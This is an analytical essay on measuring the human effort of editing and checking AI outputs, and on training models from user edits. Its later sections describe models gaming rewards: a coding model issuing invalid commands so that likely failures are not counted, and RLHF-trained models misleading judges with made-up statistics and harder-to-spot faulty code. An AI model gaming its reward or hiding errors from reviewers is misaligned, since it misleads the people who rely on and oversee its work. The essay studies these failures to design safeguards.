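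Measuring time may also miss part of the benefit. In the trial of two scribes, doctors using Microsoft's scribe reported a workload about 40 points lower than the control group on a 400-point scale, even though they saved no significant time. Perhaps the scribe let them stop taking notes while the patient was talking. But they knew they had a new tool, which may have made their answers more positive. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, a researcher from the study of 1,809 adopters also thought the time saved was too small to explain the fall in burnout.

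The total time a doctor spends on a generated note can't show how carefully they checked it. Suppose two doctors each spend two minutes on a note. One reads for 100 seconds and takes 20 to correct a dose, while the other skims for 10 seconds and spends 110 rewording sentences. Only the first is likely to catch a wrong dose. Doctors miss errors in drafts, so a trial should record when the doctor opens the draft, makes each change and approves the note, and whether they go back to the transcript.

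### Code that fails its tests

A common way to score a model that writes code is by how often its code passes unit tests, which run the code on an input and check whether the output is right. But code that fails a test may need only a small correction. In one example, a function for counting even and odd numbers fails until the programmer makes it take the absolute value of its input.

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 programmers at a large technology company to judge code that five early language models had written for short Python exercises. The programmers saw each piece of code next to a correct solution and rated the generated code's accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

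Programmers rated 75 of the 77 pieces of code that passed their tests (97%) as at least somewhat useful. They also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) as at least somewhat useful, so failing the tests didn't reliably show that code wasn't useful.

The 42% shouldn't be read as a typical rate. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many tasks where the test result conflicted with the code's similarity to the correct solution. The correct solution was also on the screen, which made it easier to see how to repair the code, whereas a programmer at work would have to find the bug first.

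Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with expected effort and 0.87 with perceived accuracy. Dibia and colleagues conclude that saving effort matters to programmers at least as much as accuracy. But the programmers didn't edit any code, and each rated effort immediately after usefulness. Someone who had just called a piece of code a good starting point was unlikely to say that it needed a lot of work. The study shows that programmers value code they expect to fix easily, but it doesn't show that they can predict how long the fix will take.

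Dibia and colleagues then looked for an automatic score that would match the usefulness ratings. They measured similarity to the correct solution as

edit similarity = 1 − Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text

and combined it with the test result:

combined score = the smaller of 1 and (test result + edit similarity)

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so code that passes scores 1 however it is written. Code that fails gets partial credit equal to its edit similarity to the solution.

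| Score | Correlation with rated usefulness |
|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| Test result | 0.61 |
| Combined score | 0.70 |

Edit similarity does poorly by itself because, like TER, it penalises correct work for differing from somebody else's version. The combined score fixes that problem for code that passes, which probably explains much of the improvement.

Edit similarity can understate the effort needed to fix code that fails. If the only mistake is a "less than" sign where there should be "less than or equal to", the edit similarity might be 0.99, although finding the mistake could take an hour. Timing programmers while they repair the code until it passes its tests would measure that time directly.

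### Acceptance and retention rates

Some coding tools suggest the next few lines as the programmer types. The companies that make them can easily count how often people accept a suggestion and how much of it stays in the file:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

retention rate = accepted text still there after a set time ÷ all accepted text

The acceptance rate doesn't measure editing effort, because programmers decide whether to accept a suggestion before they change it. It is closer to a quick rating, like the usefulness scale that Dibia and colleagues used, whose top answer was that the programmer would definitely accept the code as a starting point. Acceptance has the advantage of being a real decision at work, but a programmer may accept a suggestion just to read it more easily, then delete it.

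Retention is closer to an edit measure because it depends on what the programmer did to the text, but it counts only deletions and replacements. In the example of even and odd numbers, the programmer adds a call to the absolute-value function and keeps everything else, so retention is close to 100% for code that didn't work. If the company checks after 30 seconds, it will miss later repairs, and if it checks after a month, it will count replacements the programmer made because the project had changed. Retained code may also contain bugs that nobody has found.

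Both rates depend on which suggestions the tool shows. Suppose tool A offers 100 one-line suggestions. Programmers accept 40, and 36 of those lines remain a day later. Tool B offers 20 ten-line suggestions. Programmers accept 6, and 45 of those 60 lines remain.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 30% |
| Retention rate | 90% | 75% |
| Lines kept | 36 | 45 |
| Rejected lines shown | 60 | 140 |

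Tool A has the better rates, while tool B contributes more code but shows more than twice as many lines that programmers reject. The table can't show which tool saves more time, because that depends on how long programmers spend reading suggestions, repairing them and writing what the tool left out. Either company could raise its acceptance rate by showing only the suggestions programmers are most likely to accept, even if they lost some useful ones. These rates are good for spotting a sudden change in one tool, but comparing two tools requires timing programmers on tasks.

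### Measuring developers' speed

The research organisation METR timed such tasks in a randomised trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the software projects they were to work on. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

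Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

This is strong evidence against relying on users' own estimates of time saved. The trial compared total times and didn't test an edit measure, so it doesn't show that edit counts would have been accurate. The tools are also out of date, and the result applies to experts working on familiar code, who may have less to gain from help than newcomers.

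METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results were more favourable to AI, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes them as unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
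| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

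A study can miss a large benefit from AI if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the study, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger (METR, 2026).

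METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

Speed and value can also differ because people take on different work when they have AI, a problem METR calls task substitution. Suppose a developer uses AI to fix a bug in one hour instead of three, then spends another hour using it to build a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. Both tasks would have taken 13 hours without AI, so the developer seems 6.5 times as fast. But if the chart was worth only two hours of work, the developer produced five hours' worth of value in two hours, a gain of 2.5 times. When nobody would have done a task without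 AI, the time it would have taken by hand overstates the work saved.

A newer design compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. The researchers randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

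All participants did the same task, so they couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. The design also directly measures the difference between two models, which is often what a buyer wants to know. But it covers only one task, and without a group working without AI, it can't show how much work either model saves.

### Outputs that nobody edits

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace a boiler reads the answer and makes a decision without editing anything, whether the answer is excellent or badly wrong. Counting the absence of edits as a sign of a perfect draft would therefore give chatbots their best scores on tasks where edits provide no evidence of quality.

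To measure how useful advice is, a study should record what the person was inclined to decide before seeing the answer, what they decided afterwards, and how long they took to read and check it. It should then track how the decision turned out and compare the results with those of people who used their normal sources. If the person copies part of the answer into an email or report, the researcher can measure edits to that part. The parts left out shouldn't be counted as errors for that reason alone, because they may still have been useful.

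Measures of editing effort also miss the work users do when they prompt again instead of editing. A user who finds a letter too long can delete two paragraphs or type "make it shorter". If the user types the prompt and sends the model's next draft unchanged, the edit distance from that draft is zero. Suppose the user reads the first letter for two minutes, spends three minutes writing three follow-up prompts, and reads the new versions for four minutes. The letter took nine minutes of the user's time, none of which is counted as editing.

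The software should therefore save every prompt and draft with a timestamp. The clock should run from the first prompt until the user approves the final version. Comparing that version with both the first and last drafts shows how much the text had to change. Someone also has to sort the follow-up prompts into corrections, such as "you got the date wrong", and new tasks, such as "now write one to the landlord". Users who give up and close the window need a separate category, since they may leave no final version.

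Counting the lines a person retypes misses most of the human effort spent checking and correcting the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may change dozens of files before anyone looks at its work. The person responsible then mostly reads the changes, runs tests and asks the agent to fix problems.

The person who reviews an agent's code is often a colleague of the person who ran the agent. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased the number of lines added by 30% and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23%. But reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. A study that timed only the developers using the agents would probably have missed much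 of this added effort. The number of completed work items didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The companies weren't randomly assigned to adopt the tools, so these results depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Better models haven't removed the need for review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

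A study of agents should add up the active time of everyone involved, including time spent writing instructions, answering the agent's questions, reviewing its work and repairing it. Elapsed time can be very misleading. If a developer runs three agents for an hour each and spends 10, 15 and 20 minutes supervising them, the agents ran for 180 minutes but needed only 45 minutes of human attention. Some of METR's participants struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Software can help by logging which task a person has open, but it can't detect when they are thinking about another one.

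The study should also record how many times the reviewer sent the work back, what changes they asked for, how much of the work they discarded, and which faults were found after they approved it. Session transcripts contain some of this information. Amy Deng at METR used 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code to investigate whether such transcripts could set an upper limit on productivity gains.

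It is harder to find out how long the work would have taken without an agent, since few companies will pay someone to spend weeks repeating it by hand. Epoch AI asks three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each finished code change. This is practical for every change in a project, but the estimates could all be too high or all too low. Researchers can check them by timing engineers on a random sample of the smaller tasks, done without an agent, and comparing those times with the models' estimates.

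## Training models to need fewer edits

A company whose staff correct AI drafts every day collects thousands of pairs, each containing a draft and the version someone was willing to use. These pairs are attractive training data because they cost nothing extra. Since the people making the corrections need the result themselves, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) assume in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the edits are of reasonable quality.

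When a developer rewards a model for needing fewer edits, a fall in editing may not mean that its drafts have improved, because the model may only have learned to avoid corrections.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

Suppose a model drafts "We are thrilled to confirm your appointment in Leeds on 14 March", and the editor changes it to "Your appointment is in Leeds on 15 March". A developer can use this edit in three ways.

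The simplest training method is imitation. It raises the probability that the model writes the corrected text when given the same request, and it doesn't use the model's original draft.

The developer can also treat the edit as a preference, as if somebody had seen both texts and chosen the corrected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the usual formula for preferences and gives each text the score

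s = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

where β is a constant the developer chooses. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the corrected text while halving that of the draft, the scores differ by log 4. The formula then gives the corrected text an 80% chance of winning, and training continues to push that figure up.

Finally, the developer can penalise edit distance, usually by training a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need. The language model then writes many drafts, and reinforcement learning makes those with a low predicted edit distance more likely.

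These methods treat errors that editors miss differently. Suppose the appointment is really in York. Imitation trains the model to write "Leeds", because the corrected text contains it. Preference training mostly ignores the mistake, because it appears in both texts. An edit penalty doesn't penalize "Leeds" or any other mistake that editors overlook. Because the model generates new drafts during training, it can also produce kinds of mistake that weren't in the original data and learn to make them more often.

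When nobody edits a draft, the draft and the final text are identical, so the pair provides no signal for preference training. Imitation training still treats the draft as a correct answer.

### Combining the methods

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) compared imitation with preference training on real corrections of neural machine translations. They had 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian examples, and trained Tower-Base, an openly available language model. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correction a higher probability than the faulty draft, on test sentences that an editor had changed.

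| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 59% |
| Imitation | 62% | 57% |
| Imitation, then imitation and preferences together | 69% | 68% |

Imitation alone barely taught the model to distinguish corrections from drafts. The two share most of their words, so raising the probability of a correction also raised the probability of the draft, including its mistakes.

Preference training alone has the opposite weakness, because it can make both texts less likely. The score depends only on ratios, so the corrected text also has an 80% chance of winning if its probability falls by half and the draft's falls to an eighth of what it was. This happened in Berger and colleagues' German tests, where both texts became less likely. Starting with imitation avoids the problem, and the combination scored best or nearly best on automatic measures of translation quality. But nobody edited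 the new translations, so the study can't show that they needed less work.

Misra and colleagues measured editing with language models as simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen 3 32B edited them to fit hidden preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". In some training data the simulated user was thorough, applying every preference, and in the rest it was partial, applying only a few each time. The test always used a thorough user. The figures are edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better.

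| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the user had edited them thoroughly, presumably because copying a half-finished correction teaches the model to write half-finished text. Preference training handles partial edits better, since it requires only that the edited version be better than the original. But it did very badly on summaries that users had edited thoroughly, possibly because the resulting models tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off this repetition before measuring,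 so real users would have seen worse output.

The switching method keeps all the trained models and chooses one for each request. It favours the model whose outputs have needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. It was close to the best method in every column but never the best.

Misra and colleagues analysed the edit penalty mathematically but didn't run it, because it was hard to implement. In their analysis, the ideal model writes a text with a probability proportional to

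original probability × e^(−c/β)

where *c* is the average amount of editing that users do to that text. A false statement that no user ever corrects adds nothing to *c*, so the ideal model is as likely to make it as the original model was. The experiments have the same gap. They report only edit distance, and the simulated users were editing for style, so a summary could have become less accurate without affecting any figure in the table.

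### Learning from edits without retraining

A developer can also change the model's instructions instead of the model itself. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe the preference behind each edit in plain words, such as "second-person narrative". For a new document, their method finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their inferred preferences, and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct that description, which is an advantage over retraining the model.

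Across 200 documents, the method reduced edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. GPT-4 also acted as the user. One version that learned a single preference for every kind of document increased the editing of summaries by 35%, probably because it applied the style of one kind of document to all the others.

Three people were then given some of the summaries to edit and left 60% unchanged, compared with 77% when the model was given the preferences from the start. But the researchers had told these people which style to edit for, and nobody edited drafts from a model that had learned no preferences, so the human test doesn't show how much editing the method saves. In Gröner and Chiou's similar experiment, most of the gains found with a simulated editor did not appear with human editors.

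The best of these collections for real edits comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). They paid 18 professional writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories, including clichés, purple prose and lack of detail. Chakrabarty and colleagues then prompted the same three models to find and rewrite weak passages, using some of the edits as examples.

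Twelve of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. The average rank was about 1.5 for the writers' versions, 2.0 for the models' rewrites and 2.5 for the unedited drafts. A few examples of good editing therefore improved the text, at least in these judges' opinion. None had seen the paragraphs they judged before, but they all came from the group that had made the edits and had formal training in creative writing, so readers with different backgrounds might rank the versions differently.

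The rankings also test an assumption behind preference training. Berger and colleagues argue that a corrected text is better than the draft "by construction", because the editor wrote it to be better. The writers' version came first 65% of the time, so the assumption is usually right, but editors sometimes make a text worse or replace one mistake with another.

### Fewer errors or hidden errors

Suppose a draft contains ten errors, and an editor finds 80% of them and takes two minutes to fix each one. Editing takes 16 minutes, and two errors remain. Training could halve the editing time by halving either the number of errors or the share that the editor finds.

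| | Errors in the draft | Share found | Editing time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 80% | 16 minutes | 2 |
| Half as many errors | 5 | 80% | 8 minutes | 1 |
| Errors half as likely to be found | 10 | 40% | 8 minutes | 6 |

A reward for less editing gives both new models the same score, although one leaves six times as many errors as the other.

Small changes have the same problem. If *N* is the number of errors and *d* is the share found, then

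editing time = 2 × N × d

errors left = N × (1 − d)

Reducing *N* or *d* by a tenth shortens editing by a tenth. But if *N* starts at 10 and *d* at 80%, reducing *N* to 9 lowers the number of errors left from 2 to 1.8, while reducing *d* to 72% raises it to 2.8.

Which of these happens depends on what the model finds easier to change. The model can mislead without being designed to or intending to. If its remaining errors come from facts it doesn't know, rewording them is probably easier than correcting them.

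Even without reinforcement learning, a company that tries twenty prompts and keeps the one whose drafts need the least editing is also selecting for errors that its editors miss. So is any system that switches between models based on edit distance.

### How drafts can look easier to edit

Training a model to need fewer edits can make its errors harder to see. Suppose a report gives a total that doesn't match the table above it. A careful reader will notice the mismatch, but if the model changes the table to match the wrong total, only someone who opens the source will notice the error.

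A model can also avoid edits by making fewer claims that are specific enough to correct. If a lease requires 60 days' notice, a summary that says "the tenant must give reasonable notice" is vague enough to pass without an edit, but useless to a tenant who wants to move out. Records of edits contain relatively little evidence against such omissions. Of the changes made by Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers, 74% were replacements, 18% were deletions and only 8% were insertions. The models were also worst at imitating edits that added detail. In one passage, a character grows calm despite a noise that has been keeping her awake, and the writer added that the noise "just meant that she wasn't the only one awake". GPT-4o and the other models were much better at replacing a cliché with "unable to sleep".

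*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on the responses of real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's changes to users' code. Because the model got no penalty for code it hadn't written, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes. The team saw in its monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

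Cursor also had a problem because it discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a broken request to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures then didn't count. An edit penalty that ignores drafts people discard would create a similar incentive, because a draft too bad to edit would receive no penalty.

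Lastly, a polished draft can lower the editor's guard even if its errors are no harder to see. Neat headings, exact figures and a confident tone may lead an editor to think a paragraph doesn't need checking. Penalising editing time makes this worse in one respect, because it rewards drafts that editors don't check. If an editor normally spends six minutes comparing figures with the source and finds nothing wrong, skipping the check saves six minutes. The edit distance is zero either way, so a penalty on distance alone wouldn't reward the skipped check.

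A researcher can help separate these explanations by planting the same errors in text written in the old model's style and in the new model's. If editors miss more of them in the new style, its polish is probably making them less careful. If they catch the planted errors as often as before but miss more of the new model's own, those errors have become harder to see. Neither test detects vague or missing content. To measure that, someone who knows the task has to list what a good answer should contain before reading any drafts, then count how many of those items each draft includes.

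### Training on real people's edits

In two studies of neural machine translation, a system learned to imitate the corrections that professionals or students made as they worked. In both, the system updated itself after every sentence.

In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017), 29 translation students at Heidelberg University corrected German translations of English patents. Two systems translated each document, one that learned from the corrections and one that didn't, and different students edited the two versions.

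| Measure | Without learning | Change with learning |
|---|---|---|
| HTER (draft compared with its corrected version) | 35.5% | −5.0 points |
| TER (draft compared with the published patent translation) | 56.3% | −0.95 points |
| TER (corrected version compared with the published translation) | 54.9% | −0.5 points, not significant |
| Students' rating of the draft, from 0 to 100 | 44 | +6 |

The drafts moved much further toward what the students would accept than toward what an independent translator had written. The system may have picked up the students' choice of terms, which is useful to them and irrelevant to the published translation. The comparison also measures wording rather than accuracy, so the gap doesn't show that the system was hiding errors. Still, a researcher who saw only the HTER would have concluded that the system improved far more than the independent translations suggest.

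The model's learning reduced the students' editing time by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant, while their own practice reduced it by 29% between the first day and the fifth.

In *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*, Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2019) report a smaller study with three professional translators and two documents about medical equipment. HTER fell by 5.3 points on one document and 4.2 on the other. Average editing time per sentence fell from 37.9 to 30.4 seconds on the first, but only from 45.8 to 45.1 on the second.

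The 7.5-second saving on the first document is the difference between one translator, who had the learning system, and the two others, who didn't. The two groups swapped systems for the second document. If the first translator takes *k* times as long as the others, and learning multiplies editing time by *m*, then k × m = 30.4 ÷ 37.9 and m ÷ k = 45.1 ÷ 45.8. So *m* is about 0.89, which means learning saved roughly 11% of editing time. This is a rough guess because there were only three translators.

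Domingo and colleagues conclude from the smaller number of edits that the learning system produced "more correct translations". That conclusion needs evidence that the editors were still finding the errors, but nobody checked. Nobody counted the errors in the patents study either. None of these experiments tested the question directly, by training a model to reduce real editors' work and then having independent reviewers look for errors in its drafts and in the finished texts.

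### What happens when training rewards approval

The closest evidence on hidden errors comes from models trained to win human approval rather than to need fewer edits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models on human feedback in the usual way. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after the training were correct, without knowing which were which.

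For questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the other predicted how people would judge answers to this kind of question. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
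|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. People approved of them more often largely because they missed more of the errors.

Similar changes could make a draft look easier to edit. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. In one case the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program failed almost three-quarters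 of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem failed fewer than half and was much easier to recognize as wrong.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

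If something similar happened with editing, training could appear to save a lot of time while leaving more errors in the text. Suppose that editors found 70% of errors before the model's training and 52% afterwards, roughly the shares of wrong programs that people rejected. If a draft had ten errors and each took two minutes to fix, editing time would fall from 14 minutes to 10.4, but the number of errors left would rise from 3 to 4.8.

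### Whether editors are harder to fool

An obvious reply is that editors inspect a text more closely than raters do, since they may have to put their name to it. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that programmers trying to get real work done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, so they report each attempt to cheat as a bug.

Wen and colleagues' findings may not fully apply to editing. Their judges had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people more than ten minutes to read. Many of them couldn't have checked the answer properly, whereas an editor with an afternoon and the source document could. The models were also small and are now old, and people only had to say whether an output was correct, not repair it.

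The programming results are harder to dismiss because those judges had ten minutes, could run the code, and earned more for correct decisions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes in judging them because the errors were harder to find.

Careful editors also don't remove the incentive to make errors harder to find. If an editor finds 95% of ten errors and spends two minutes on each, editing takes 19 minutes and leaves half an error on average. If the editor finds only half as many, editing takes half as long but leaves more than five errors. Users' complaints help only with faults that users notice.

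It should help more to check drafts in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing they are. An editor who compares every dose in a medical note with the prescription will catch a wrong dose in a polished sentence as easily as in a clumsy one. If the editor instead decides what to check from how the text reads, a model can learn to influence that decision.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most important safeguard is to have someone independent compare a sample of finished texts with the sources, before and after training. This takes a lot of expert time, because serious errors may be rare. Suppose that 2% of finished documents contain a serious error before training. A researcher would need about 1,140 documents from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 minutes per document, that is 285 hours of expert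 time for each version. Testing with planted errors takes fewer documents, but the researcher has to collect new errors after each round of training.

Developers can look at examples themselves with much less effort. But Wen and colleagues point out that developers, being human, may miss the same errors.

A second safeguard is to put leftover errors into the reward:

cost = editing time + penalty × errors left

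With a penalty of 10 minutes for each missed error, the draft in the earlier example scores 36 minutes before training. It scores 18 minutes if training halves the number of errors, and 68 if training halves the share of errors the editor finds. The model whose errors are harder to find scores worse than the original whenever the penalty is above 2 minutes, the time it takes to fix an error.

It is difficult to know how many errors are left. If reviewers check only one document in twenty, the developer can multiply each penalty by 20 to keep the average right. But a draft with two leftover errors then usually gets no penalty and occasionally gets one of 400 minutes. Learning from such erratic scores takes much more data. A second model could estimate the leftover errors in every document, but the language model might then learn to write drafts that get low estimates despite their errors.

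Reviewers can miss the same errors as editors, which may cancel the penalty's effect. Suppose reviewers find half of the ordinary leftover errors but only one in twelve of the hidden ones. The model that makes half as many errors then has a total of 8 + 5 = 13 minutes, and so does the model that hides them. Reviewers therefore need better evidence than the editors had, such as the original records, not just more time.

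For some tasks, developers can check the output directly. They can run generated code against a large set of tests that the model hasn't seen, and reward the model for passing them as well as for needing few edits. Writing those tests takes work, and they cover only the cases their writers thought of. Medical notes and letters usually have no equivalent to these tests.

Developers should also test the trained model with editors whose edits they didn't use for training. Suppose the model's HTER falls from 30% to 20% for the editors whose edits trained it, but only to 27% for new ones. Most of the first group's improvement then comes from the model matching their habits. That may be what a personal writing assistant is for, but a company choosing a model for all its staff should expect the smaller gain. The test leaves less training data, because developers have to exclude the new editors'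 corrections. Misra and colleagues did a version of this test by switching to a different language model as the simulated user, and their main results still held.

New editors can't replace independent checks, because they may miss the same errors as the old ones. For example, twelve of thirteen editors left the wrong angle in the origami description, so recruiting a few more would probably not have revealed it.

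Developers can also limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour, as Misra and colleagues do with β in their objective. A tight limit gives the model less room to learn to make errors that editors miss, but also less room to improve. It is safer to start with a tight limit and loosen it only while independent checks show that the errors remaining after editing aren't increasing. If they increase, the developer should return to the earlier version, even if editors are finishing faster.
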